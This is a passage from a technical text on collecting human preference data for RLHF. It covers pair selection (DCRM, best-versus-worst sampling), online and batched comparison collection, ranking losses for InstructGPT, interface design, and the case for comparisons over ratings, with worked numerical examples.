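| Two best-of-N samples chosen in the same way | 383 | 0.6% |
| Two samples from the same reinforcement learning policy | 8,665 | 13.4% |
| Samples from two different models or selection methods | 9,636 | 14.9% |

The counts add up to 64,709, slightly fewer than the 64,832 comparisons the paper reports elsewhere. About 44% of the pairs include a human summary, and another 42% contain two samples from the same source. In 37% of all pairs, a sample from one early supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters is compared with either another of its samples or a human summary.

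The researchers had no systematic plan for these proportions and chose whatever seemed best at the time. They think a simpler procedure would probably have produced similar results. The mixture in the table worked, but the paper does not show that it was the best one.

The researchers also used human summaries to monitor the labelers. Most batches included comparisons between human summaries and samples from the supervised model. Neither source changed, so a shift in how often labelers preferred one to the other would suggest that their standards had changed, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

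### How different the completions should be

Two samples from one model can be so similar that a labeler has little basis for choosing between them. People agreed least often, about 65% of the time, when both summaries came from the same reinforcement learning policy, and most often, about 85% of the time, when one came from a supervised model and the other from a person. Very different completions are easier to judge, but the reward model may soon learn nothing more from them.

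The loss function shows both effects. Let q be the probability that a labeler prefers the first completion, and p the reward model's prediction of q. With the usual loss, an answer favoring the first completion pushes the score difference up in proportion to 1 − p, and an answer favoring the second pushes it down in proportion to p. The average push is therefore q − p, and the standard deviation of the push from a single answer is √(q(1 − q)). The last column gives the number of answers at which the average push is as large as its random error.

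| Pair | q | p | Average push | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar completions | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 24 |
| Clearly different completions, early in training | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Clearly different completions, after the model has learned the difference | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | no number is enough |

Clear differences are easy to learn, but a reward model also needs to make fine distinctions, because in reinforcement learning it scores many completions from the same policy, which are often similar. A reward model trained only on pairs of one human and one machine summary could predict most choices by recognizing human writing. That would be useless during reinforcement learning, when a machine writes every completion.

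Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tested how the source of the response pairs affects training with DPO. They used 60,000 prompts and had an existing reward model, not people, score the responses. When both responses came from one model, they drew five samples and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. When they used two models, they drew one response from each. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which a judge, GPT-4o mini, preferred the trained model's response to one from GPT-4, adjusted for length.

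| Source of the training pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| The trained model itself | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| One response each from Gemma and Mistral, with the reward model choosing | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| The same pairs, with Gemma's response always chosen | 13.3 | 10.3 |

Always choosing the response from Gemma, the stronger model, worked worst. The reward model preferred Mistral's response in roughly 30% of these pairs, so by its standard the fixed rule mislabeled them. Gemma's responses also had a recognizable style, including more emojis, which the trained models picked up. When one source always wins, training can reward any feature that distinguishes its writing, whether or not that feature makes a response better.

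The advantage of using a single source is less certain, because the single-source pairs were the extremes of five samples, while the mixed pairs were not selected this way. When Huang and Goyal used their own rule to choose mixed pairs from five responses per model, the results rose to 16.8 for Llama 2 and 24.5 for Llama 3.2. Applying the same rule to the trained model's own responses gave 22.4 and 24.8. Llama 2 clearly did better with its own responses, but the difference almost disappeared for Llama 3.2.

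Their selection rule looks for pairs in which one response is much better but otherwise similar. For each pair, it computes

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - 0.5}{e + d + 1}$$

Here Δr is the difference in reward between the two responses. The edit distance e is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and d is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Suppose two pairs have the same difference in reward. The first has an e of 99 and a d of 20, so its denominator is 120. The second has an e of 429 and a d of 50, so its denominator is 480 and its DCRM is a quarter of the first pair's.

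Across many trained models, the average DCRM of the training pairs had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate. The difference in log-probability alone had a correlation of −0.55, which is only slightly weaker, so the combined formula adds less than its design might suggest. But selecting pairs for similarity alone isn't enough. Without the reward, the formula picked nearly identical pairs, and Llama 2's win rate fell from 22.4 to 14.8, not far above the untrained model's 12.6.

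### Pairing the highest score with the lowest

*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the usual way to build pairs for DPO. A developer samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and uses the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The paper cites earlier work in which five samples per prompt were enough for a substantial gain. The method suits a small number of samples from the model being trained. Two random samples often have close scores, so the reward model may rank them wrongly, but the highest- and lowest-scoring of five usually differ enough for the ranking to be right.

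Sampling more responses can make the lowest-scoring one less useful as the rejected response. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five averages 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 averages 2.5. A response that far below the mean may be obviously broken, and the policy rarely writes anything like it. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that training worked best when the rejected response scored about two standard deviations below the mean, and that results kept improving as the chosen response's score rose. The paper therefore recommends using the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of a random five as the rejected one. It uses the lowest of five to approximate a response two standard deviations below the mean, although under a normal distribution the lowest of five usually scores higher than that.

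Errors in the reward model cause a different problem, because the highest score often belongs to a response that the model overrates. Suppose errors and true quality are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of the top-scoring response's lead over the mean is then error. With 100 samples, its score is 3.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but its true quality is only 1.8 above. A policy that imitates this response improves, but also learns the features that the reward model overrates. People who label the pair can correct such mistakes, so best-of-N samples carry less risk in data like Stiennon's than in pairs ranked only by a reward model.

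Extreme pairs can also differ in too many irrelevant ways. Huang and Goyal compared their rule with highest-against-lowest pairing on the same five responses from the trained model. Their rule raised Llama 3.2's win rate from 22.8 to 24.8. For Llama 2 it made almost no difference, probably because that model's responses to a prompt were already similar.

Which pair is most useful may also change during training. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, estimate how much one DPO update on a pair would improve the expected quality of the policy's writing. They study text that should match a particular user's style, where an external measure gives each response a quality score u. If the gradients for different responses are nearly perpendicular and equally long, the gain is roughly proportional to

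$$(1 - \sigma(z))\,(w^+ u^+ - w^- u^-)$$

The plus and minus signs mark the chosen and rejected responses. Each weight w is the probability of the response under the current policy divided by its probability under the model that generated the samples. z is the difference that the DPO loss feeds into the logistic function, so σ(z) is close to 1 when the policy already separates the pair strongly in the right direction.

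At the start of training, both weights are 1 and z is 0, so the gain depends only on u⁺ − u⁻, and the best pair is the highest-scoring completion and the lowest-scoring one. Later, the factor 1 − σ(z) is larger for pairs that the policy has not yet learned to separate. Without the weights, the formula gives 0.018 × 0.8, or about 0.014, for a pair with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and z = 4. A pair with scores of 0.7 and 0.4 and z = 0 gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, about ten times as much.

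Jin and colleagues mainly criticize methods that use the model's own likelihood ratios as scores and pair the highest- and lowest-scoring completions. These pairs are often trivial to tell apart, and a likelihood ratio need not reflect what the user wants. They report that their selection method improved style and quality over standard versions of DPO on personalized writing tasks. Their method relies on an external measure of quality, so it can't help developers who have no such measure or don't trust it.

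### The endless rally in Pong

Comparisons can become outdated, however well developers choose the pairs. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of spreading them out. On the Atari game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

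A program, not people, compared the clips in this experiment, so labeling errors did not cause the failure. The comparisons covered only the situations that an untrained agent reaches. It probably misses the ball often and rarely wins a point, so its clips contain much more evidence about losing points than about scoring them. The reward predictor learned part of the true reward, and the agent then became skilled enough to reach situations where the missing part mattered.

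A language model starts out producing readable text, and the KL penalty limits how far it moves from there, but the same thing can happen on a smaller scale. Suppose the starting model ends one summary in 10,000 with the words "Any advice?", and training raises this to half of all summaries. A set of 5,000 pairs from the starting model contains about one such summary, which gives the reward model almost no evidence of whether people like this ending. If the reward model scores the ending too highly, the policy will use it more often without any labeler seeing the result.

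New comparisons of the changed policy's summaries would fix this quickly. If half of the summaries have the ending, half of the pairs will contain one summary with it and one without, and the labelers' choices will show whether it helps. Researchers call comparisons on-policy when the completions come from the model in training or a recent version of it.

### Collecting comparisons while the policy trains

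To keep comparisons on-policy, Ziegler and colleagues built an online system, in which people label the policy's latest completions during reinforcement learning. The policy trains on N_π = 2 million completions in total. Before the nth one, the system must have at least l(n) labels:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N_r - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

N₀ is the number of labels people supply before reinforcement learning starts, and N_r is the final total. With 10,000 labels at the start and 60,000 in all, for example, the schedule requires 31,875 labels after a quarter of training and 47,500 at the halfway point. The rate of labeling falls steadily to zero, because a reward model needs many labels early on but also some on completions from the later policy.

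Training pauses if labelers fall behind schedule, so the system keeps at least 1,000 requests waiting for them to prevent this. It trains the reward model once before reinforcement learning, then retrains it 19 times, with an equal number of new labels between retrainings. Half of the labels that arrive during training are due in the first 29% of training, so the retraining is also concentrated early, when the policy is probably changing fastest.

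Some requests contained two samples from the current policy and two from the reference model it started from. The researchers used the answers to measure how often the policy beat the reference model and to train the reward model.

For the style tasks, online collection had no advantage over offline collection, in which all the training comparisons come from the reference model. For summaries, it seemed to help. When each model was trained on 60,000 labels, labelers preferred the online model's summary to the offline model's for 65% of news articles. For Reddit posts, the paper reports 64% in its results table but 71% in its introduction, and does not explain the difference. The 64% is easier to interpret because the paper describes how it was measured, by majority vote of three labelers on each of 1,024 posts.

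The online model's news summaries also shared more words and phrases with the human-written ones, scoring about 3 points higher on ROUGE, a standard measure of overlap. According to a footnote, this gap may be largely noise, because training runs varied considerably and repeating them with human labelers was expensive. The labelers' preferences call for the same caution. With 1,024 posts, the 64% preference for the online model is unlikely to be due to the choice of posts alone, but another run of either method might have produced a better or worse model. In the same table, a Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. Since doubling the data can appear to make a model worse, a single result of 64% is modest evidence for online collection.

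The researchers still concluded that they needed online data to get the best summaries. They noticed, for example, that the offline Reddit model often made inaccurate statements. But they had three practical complaints about the system:

- Labeling, reward model training and reinforcement learning all had to run together, which made the software much more complicated, and a bug in any one of them stopped everything.
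- It was hard to change and test one part of the learning process alone. To find a problem, the researchers often had to switch to offline training and then switch back.
- Quality control had to keep pace with training. By the time the labeling company identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers.

The changing policy also weakened one of the company's checks on its workers. The company mixed in test questions that used samples from the reference model and on which several trusted labelers had already agreed. At first, workers could not tell these from real questions. As training changed the policy's writing, the two kinds became distinguishable, so a careless worker could in principle have learned to take care only on the tests.

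Labelers rewarded the summarization models for copying, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check. Ziegler and colleagues say that online collection made this problem harder to notice and correct. The offline data had the same weakness because the researchers had expected to need online data and asked for equally fast answers in both cases. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well offline collection would have worked with slower, more careful labeling.

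### Collecting comparisons in batches

As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting comparisons in batches. Developers train a reward model on one batch and keep it fixed while the policy trains, then sample from the new policy to collect the next batch and repeat. Each batch can take days or weeks, which leaves time to find poor labels before anyone trains on them. Developers can also work on the reward model without running the rest of the system. Ziegler and colleagues point out that batches suit established methods for choosing the most informative examples to label, since the comparisons train only the reward model.

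Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach in 2020. They trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how the data grew over four generations of reward models.

| Reward model | New comparisons | New comparisons with a reinforcement learning policy | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 0 | 10,790 |
| Second | 31,124 | 0 | 41,914 |
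| Third | 5,231 | 2,599 | 47,145 |
| Fourth | 17,564 | 12,081 | 64,709 |

Labelers saw no summaries from a policy trained with reinforcement learning until the third reward model. Such summaries then appeared in half of the new comparisons and later in more than two thirds. The last batch included 4,037 comparisons between samples from a policy that had moved 19 nats from its starting model. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy was 18 nats from its own starting model, so its reward model had been trained on text from a similar distance. This reduces the need to extrapolate but doesn't remove it, because two policies can move equally far in different directions.

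Stiennon's summaries were much better than Ziegler's, but collecting comparisons in batches doesn't explain all of the improvement. Stiennon's team also used larger models, started from a supervised summarizer and trained their labelers far more closely. They did not run an online version for comparison.

Meta used repeated batches on a larger scale for Llama 2. Its annotators supplied comparisons every week, more than 1.4 million in total, and Meta trained five versions of the chat model. Before each new round of training, it collected comparisons using the latest version, because the reward model's accuracy could drop quickly on text unlike its training data. Meta also used public comparison data from other models, at first because it had little of its own, and kept that data alongside the on-policy comparisons because it saw no harm from doing so.

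In another part of the same process, using only fresh samples caused the policy to lose some skills. In the early rounds, each version learned to imitate the best of several samples from the version just before it. The third version became worse at some things, including writing rhyming poems. The developers then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data, which they say fixed the problem.

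### Matching the reward model to the policy

A reward model can do well on a fixed test and still be a poor guide for reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduces a fixed test of how well reward models recognize good completions, and also uses some of the models for PPO training. Four reward models that matched the policy and its training prompts scored between 60.0 and 68.7 on the test, but the policies trained with them performed almost equally well on other tasks, with average scores between 59.5 and 60.4.

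Reward models that did not match the policy, or that were trained on different kinds of prompts, also scored well on the test. They were good at picking the best of several samples but lagged behind when used to train a policy. This makes sense because picking the best sample leaves the policy unchanged, whereas PPO can move it towards text on which the reward model is unreliable.

The result supports testing a reward model with the policy it will train, but it's weaker evidence for on-policy comparisons. The matched models in the experiment started from versions of Tulu 8B, an open language model, so part of what they shared with the policy was their origin. The mismatched group also had both an unrelated starting model and unfamiliar prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one matters.

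### What repeated rounds can do to a policy

In repeated rounds, the policy's own output determines the next comparisons, and this loop can have effects of its own. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyze it for identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO that doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. Its optimal policy has the form

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{v(y)/\beta}$$

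where v(y) is the average probability that y beats a completion drawn from the sampling distribution. A completion's score therefore depends on which opponents it meets.

Suppose people prefer completion A to B with probability 0.6, A to C with probability 0.6, and B to C with probability 0.9, so A beats both others. The table gives each completion's average win rate under two ways of sampling opponents, counting a comparison of a completion with itself as 0.5.

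| Opponents | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C equally often | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| A 60%, B 30%, C 10% | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

With equal sampling, B ranks first because it reliably beats the weak completion C. If better completions appear more often, as they do when a good model writes them, A ranks first. On-policy sampling can therefore improve the ranking. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the order is the same under any sampling that includes every completion, but sampling the better completions more often can still widen the gaps between the top ones and make the policy less varied.

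Chen and colleagues then let each round's policy influence the next. In their model, a proportion λ of the samples comes from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source. A second setting, α, controls how closely the reference model follows the policy. At α = 0 the reference never changes, and at α = 1 each new policy becomes the next reference.

If preferences form a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors, the policy may never settle. Suppose each of three completions beats the next with probability 0.5 + a. With equal probabilities for the fixed source and the original reference model, the policy keeps oscillating when

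$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 \lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

With a = 0.3, fully on-policy sampling and a fixed reference, oscillation occurs only when β is below 0.17. If the reference follows the policy closely, with α = 0.9, it occurs at any β below 0.40. Each round raises the probability of the completion that beats the current most probable one, until it becomes the most probable and loses to the next.

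If people's preferences form a clear and consistent ranking, the policy can lose variety. With α = 1, it eventually puts all its probability on the top completion. A partly fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still nearly collapse when λ/(β(1 − α)) is large. Sampling partly from other sources, keeping some weight on the original reference model and using a larger β all make the process more stable. *Scaling Up RL* and other work reported gains from replacing the reference model during training. The theory doesn't rule out these gains, because it concerns what happens after many rounds.

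Chen and colleagues tested the predictions with preference data from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated responses. They built 118 sets of four responses with cyclic preferences and 4,924 with a consistent ranking, and calculated 3,000 rounds for different settings. As predicted, oscillation and loss of variety grew with α and with λ/β. But the researchers did not train a language model, and they made cycles more likely by picking one quality, such as correctness or verbosity, at random for each pair of responses and comparing only the ratings on that quality. A real labeler who weighs the same qualities in every comparison would probably produce fewer cycles, so how often oscillation would occur in practice is unclear.

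## How many completions a labeler sees at once

A labeler has to read the prompt before judging any completion, and the prompt can take longer to read than the completions do. At 250 words a minute, a 500-token news article takes about 90 seconds. InstructGPT's longest prompts, at about 2,000 tokens, take six minutes. Showing more completions on the same screen spreads that time over more judgments. If the prompt takes P seconds to read and each completion takes C seconds, the reading time per completion on a screen with K completions is

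$$\frac{P}{K} + C$$

Ziegler and colleagues said they showed labelers four completions instead of two to spread the time spent reading the prompt over more completions. Their summaries had at most 75 tokens, which take about 14 seconds to read. With a 500-token article, a labeler reads for about 117 seconds to compare two summaries of that length and 144 seconds to compare four, so doubling the number of summaries adds only 23% to the reading time.

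The time saved is much smaller when the prompt is short. At InstructGPT's median prompt length of 64 tokens, reading the prompt takes about 12 seconds. If each answer takes a minute to read, going from two answers to four raises the total reading time by 91%, from 132 seconds to 252.

### Choosing the best completion

In the simplest interface, the labeler sees two completions and picks the better one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the labeler's choice. If the reward model scores the two completions 1.2 and 0.4, the predicted probability that the labeler picks the first is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37 if they do.

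For a choice among four, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the logistic function with the softmax, which turns any number of scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If the labeler picks completion b, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{r(x, y_i)}}$$

The 2019 paper prints this formula without the minus sign. Minimizing the printed version would make the chosen completion less likely to win, so the omission is presumably a misprint. With two completions, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

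Suppose the four scores are 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5. The softmax gives the completions probabilities of 0.51, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.09. If the labeler picks the first, the loss is 0.68, and the update pushes the first score up with a strength of 0.49 and the others down with strengths of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.09, so the second-highest score falls the most.

The answer shows that the first completion beat each of the other three, but not how those three compare with one another. If a developer stored it as three separate pairs, the predicted probability of the answer would change from 0.51 to 0.44, the product of the first completion's chances of winning each pair (0.69, 0.75 and 0.85). Multiplying those chances treats the three wins as independent. But they all depend on the same completion, and a labeler who prefers it to one rival will probably prefer it to the others too.

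Four completions are also harder to judge than two. One summary may be inaccurate, another ungrammatical, a third repetitive, and the fourth may leave out the main point. The labeler must then decide which fault matters least, and Ziegler and colleagues found this difficult to do consistently even when they labeled the samples themselves. They suggested asking people to describe or correct a problem in a summary. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

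### Ranking four to nine completions

InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine completions for each prompt. They first graded each completion separately and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it. A second page then showed all the completions together, and the labelers sorted them into columns from best to worst. The researchers encouraged ties between completions of similar quality.

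A ranking without ties gives a winner for every possible pair. For K completions there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four completions and 36 for nine. Ouyang and colleagues averaged the usual loss over these pairs:

$$L = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

In each pair, y_c is the completion the labeler ranked higher. If the labeler ranks the four completions above in the order of their scores, the six losses range from 0.17 to 0.55 and average 0.36.

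A loss can also use a whole ranking without splitting it into pairs. Lambert describes one based on the Plackett-Luce model, which the developers of the open chat model Starling chose. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. Each choice has a softmax probability. In the example these are 0.509, 0.466 and 0.646, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.153 (their product) and a loss of 1.88 (its negative log). Ziegler's labelers made the first of these choices, picking the best of four.

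### How much an answer can convey

An answer can convey at most log₂(n) bits of information, where n is the number of possible answers. The reading times in the table assume a 500-token article and 75-token summaries.

| Screen | Possible answers | Most information | Pairs with a known winner | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two | 2 | 1 bit | 1 | 2.0 minutes |
| Choose the best of four | 4 | 2 bits | 3 | 2.4 minutes |
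| Rank four | 24 | 4.6 bits | 6 | 2.4 minutes |
| Rank nine | 362,880 | 18.5 bits | 36 | 3.5 minutes |

Ranking nine completions can convey 18.5 times as much information as choosing between two, for less than twice the reading. The ranking's 36 pairwise comparisons carry 18.5 bits rather than 36 because some follow from others. If A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C.

Ranking greatly reduces how much a labeler has to read, but it reduces the number of decisions much less. A labeler who sorts completions by comparing two at a time learns at most one bit from each comparison, so sorting nine takes at least 19 comparisons.

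Real choices also yield much less information than these limits, which are reached only when every possible answer is equally likely beforehand and labelers never make mistakes. A choice is less informative when one completion is obviously best. Labelers also disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues gave the same four completions to different labelers, two labelers picked the same one 38% of the time for happy continuations and 46% for Reddit summaries, compared with 25% for random picks.

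A simple model converts these agreement rates into bits. Suppose one of the four completions is the best, every labeler picks it with the same probability, and mistakes fall equally on the other three. If labelers agree 38% of the time, each picks the best completion 56% of the time, and an answer conveys about 0.3 bits, compared with 2 bits if labelers made no mistakes. Agreement of 46% corresponds to about 0.5 bits.

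InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If that rate applied to a choice between two, the same reasoning would give about 0.36 bits per answer, which is in the same range. This suggests that noise can remove most of the theoretical advantage of a longer list, but it doesn't show that two options are as good as four, because the labelers and tasks were different.

Ties further reduce the number of usable pairs a ranking produces. Ouyang and colleagues left tied pairs out of the training data, so if a labeler sorts nine completions into three tied groups of three, only 27 of the 36 pairs remain.

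### Why shuffled pairs caused overfitting

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over it.

In a ranking of nine, each completion appears in eight pairs. Shuffling spreads those pairs across the training run, so the model may already have updated on a completion seven times by the time it reaches the eighth pair. This repetition happens within a single epoch, and InstructGPT's reward model overfitted quickly when it trained for more than one epoch.

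Suppose a labeler mistakenly ranks a confident but false answer first out of nine, so it wins all eight of its pairs. Training on the first few pairs could lead the reward model to score this particular text highly, perhaps because of an unusual phrase in it. The model can then predict the later pairs by recognizing the text, so the training loss falls without the model learning anything that helps it score other answers.

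To fix this, Ouyang and colleagues treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single element of a training batch. The model scores each completion once, and the average loss over all the pairs contributes to a single update. The model therefore can't memorize a completion from one pair and use it on the next pair from the same ranking. A mistaken ranking still affects the model, but only through one update. The researchers report that this greatly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons.

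Processing all of a prompt's pairs together also saved computation. Nine completions need nine passes through the network, while processing their 36 pairs separately would take two passes per pair, or 72. Ouyang and colleagues give 36 instead of 72, apparently counting each pair as one pass. A batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 pairs but needed at most 576 passes.

Averaging over the pairs gives every prompt the same weight. Lambert points out that without averaging, prompts with more completions would dominate the loss. A ranking of nine would count six times as much as a ranking of four. But equal weights can undercount longer rankings, since a ranking of nine can convey four times as much information as a ranking of four. The best weight is probably somewhere in between, depending on how reliable the longer rankings are.

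The overlap between pairs also makes dataset sizes misleading. InstructGPT's 33,207 training prompts, with four to nine completions each, would give between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed. These pairs contain far less evidence than the same number of comparisons on separate prompts. But separate comparisons take much longer. In the news example, 36 comparisons on 36 different articles take about 70 minutes of reading, compared with 3.5 minutes for one ranking of nine completions. The extra time covers 35 more articles, which helps most when the reward model has been trained on too few kinds of prompt.

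### Why chat interfaces went back to two

Bai's labelers at Anthropic compared two replies at a time, in the same year Ouyang and colleagues published their work on rankings. Lambert shows the same layout in a version of ChatGPT and in Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. He calls interface design more of an art than a science, because researchers have rarely studied how small changes in an interface affect its users.

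In a live conversation, the labeler wrote the latest message and has already read everything before it. P is therefore close to zero, so showing more replies at once saves almost no time on reading the prompt. The replies are also often long. At 300 words each, two take 2.4 minutes to read and four take 4.8 minutes.

A conversation needs only one reply to continue, so a choice between two is enough. Ranking the rejected replies interrupts the exchange, and the labeler may have to wait while the system generates the extra replies. Developers can use a choice between two directly in the reward model's loss or in DPO without handling overlapping pairs, and can spend the time saved on a wider range of prompts.

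With image generators, by contrast, a person can take in each picture at a glance, so C is very small and choosing among more pictures takes little extra effort. Midjourney shows several pictures for each request, and Lambert describes such companies using people's selections to train their models.

The reasons for showing few completions are weaker when the completions are short and share a long prompt. A lawyer who has spent twenty minutes reading a contract could reasonably rank six one-paragraph summaries of it. Similarly, a labeler who has read a long agent transcript could rank several proposed next actions, because they all share that history. When labelers compare whole agent runs, the task is short and each run is long, so even two may be too many.

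### Comparing groups of clips

A fair test of two interfaces would give the same people equal time with each and compare the resulting models. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on simulated robots. Its interface lets a person compare whole groups of clips at once.

The software sorts the clips into a hierarchy by similarity and displays it as a circular chart. Clicking a branch selects all the clips in it. The person picks two groups, watches them side by side and says which is closer to the desired behavior. Before answering, they can remove a clip that doesn't fit or move it to the other group. Colored lines on the chart show earlier comparisons, and gray lines mark suggested new ones on which the reward predictors disagree.

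The software then turns the answer into pairs with one clip from each group. It samples as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group, enough for every clip to appear at least once. For groups of eight and five clips, it uses eight of the 40 possible pairs. The researchers had tried using every pair, as earlier work proposed, but the resulting policies often got stuck in mediocre behavior. The cause may be similar to InstructGPT's problem with shuffled rankings, since one judgment produces many overlapping pairs.

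Ten people with at least a year of experience in reinforcement learning tried both interfaces on Hopper, the one-legged robot from the 2017 experiments. They gave feedback for 21 minutes with each interface, and the researchers varied which came first.

| Measure | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences recorded in equal time | baseline | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
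| Average reward of the trained policy | 648 | 1,043 |

Nine of the ten participants recorded more preferences with groups, and seven got a better policy. They rated the group interface as more efficient and more useful but harder to use. One participant, who got good policies from both interfaces, found the group interface "more cognitively demanding". The researchers don't claim statistical significance for the difference in reward because the sample was small.

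The 86.7% figure counts pairs the software derived rather than judgments people made, so it overstates the gain in information for the same reason that InstructGPT's pair counts do. The policies are better evidence, but with ten people and one task, they support only a tentative conclusion.

Kompatscher and colleagues also ran simulations in which a program made the comparisons on six control tasks. After 400 comparisons with each method, exploring the clips and comparing groups gave a final reward 69.34% higher on average than comparing pairs, on a normalized scale. When they instead held the number of derived preferences equal, comparing groups that the software selected did worse than comparing pairs. Groups chosen through exploration did slightly better than pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

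Grouping therefore seems to help mainly by producing more preferences from the same number of answers. Choosing informative comparisons may also help, but the simulation probably exaggerates this benefit, because the program simulating an exploring person chose groups using their true average rewards. A real person could only estimate those rewards by watching the clips.

These results probably transfer poorly to text. The interface works best with fewer than 200 clips per round, and the researchers doubt that their chart would scale to language models, which have a much larger range of behavior. A more basic obstacle is that a person can watch eight robots at once but has to read eight paragraphs one at a time. Grouping by similarity is also riskier for text, because two answers can be nearly identical except for a number that makes one of them wrong.

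Some of the ideas could still work for very short completions, such as headlines or product names, because a person can scan several at once. A record of earlier comparisons could also help a labeler who ranks many answers to one long prompt.

With DxHF, a recent design for longer text, the labeler still makes one choice between two responses, but the interface makes them easier to compare. It uses a language model to break each response into separate claims and draws links between similar claims in the two responses. DxHF is one of six designs that Shi (2026) sets out side by side in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*. Shi also argues that researchers too often treat the interface as an implementation detail.

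## Ratings, ties and strength of preference

A labeler could also score each completion separately, and the reward model would learn to predict the score. A rating from 1 to 10 can convey up to log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, so rating both completions in a pair can convey up to 6.6 bits, while a choice between them conveys at most 1. But researchers found ratings hard to use in practice, and most now ask for comparisons. Many also ask how much better the chosen completion is, which recovers some of the information that a plain choice loses.

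### Why comparisons replaced scores

In an earlier version of their project, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10. Two good labelers often put the samples in roughly the same order but used different numbers. One might rate three summaries 6, 7 and 8, and the other 2, 5 and 9. The researchers had to normalize the ratings before combining them.

Ratings also made careless work harder to detect. When most scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a worker could pass the quality checks by entering one of those values every time. When comparing shuffled pairs with a clear winner, a worker who doesn't read the completions is right only half the time.

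The ratings also drifted during training because labelers adjusted to the samples they were seeing. As the policy improves, a summary that earned a 7 in the first week might earn a 5 a month later, so the reward model would get different scores for the same quality. Comparisons largely avoid this problem because a labeler who has become two points stricter is stricter about both completions in a pair and still prefers the same one.

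In 2017 Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons for a similar reason. People gave more consistent comparisons than scores, especially on the robot tasks. The researchers also tested whether scores would work better if perfectly consistent. A program supplied the true total reward of each clip, and the researchers fitted the reward predictor to these totals by minimizing squared error.

On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from exact scores. This is likely because the size of the rewards varied widely, which makes the totals hard to predict, whereas a comparison depends only on which total is larger. On Atari, the two methods often performed quite differently, but neither was consistently better. The researchers had clipped the Atari rewards, so the predictor effectively had to learn only their sign. They couldn't do this on the robot tasks, where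 learning depends on how large the rewards are.

The program's scores did not drift or bunch together, so this experiment leaves out the human inconsistency that had led the researchers to prefer comparisons. Comparisons probably have a larger advantage when people give the feedback.

### When both completions are bad

A choice between two dangerous answers about a drug dose looks the same in the data as a choice between two excellent ones. Either choice trains the reward model only to score one answer higher than the other. Low ratings for both dangerous answers would record that they are bad. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt also leave the reward model free to add any constant to all of that prompt's scores. Ratings can determine this constant if labelers apply the same standard to every prompt.

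*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a way to add this information to ordinary preference data. The reward model assigns a probability to every rating on a scale, instead of giving a completion one score. If p_c and p_r are the probabilities for the chosen and rejected completions, the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is

$$P = \sum_{s} p_c(s) \sum_{s' < s} p_r(s')$$

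Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the model gives the chosen completion probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the three ratings. It gives the rejected completion probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chosen completion gets the higher rating with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63. The two ratings are equal with probability 0.26.

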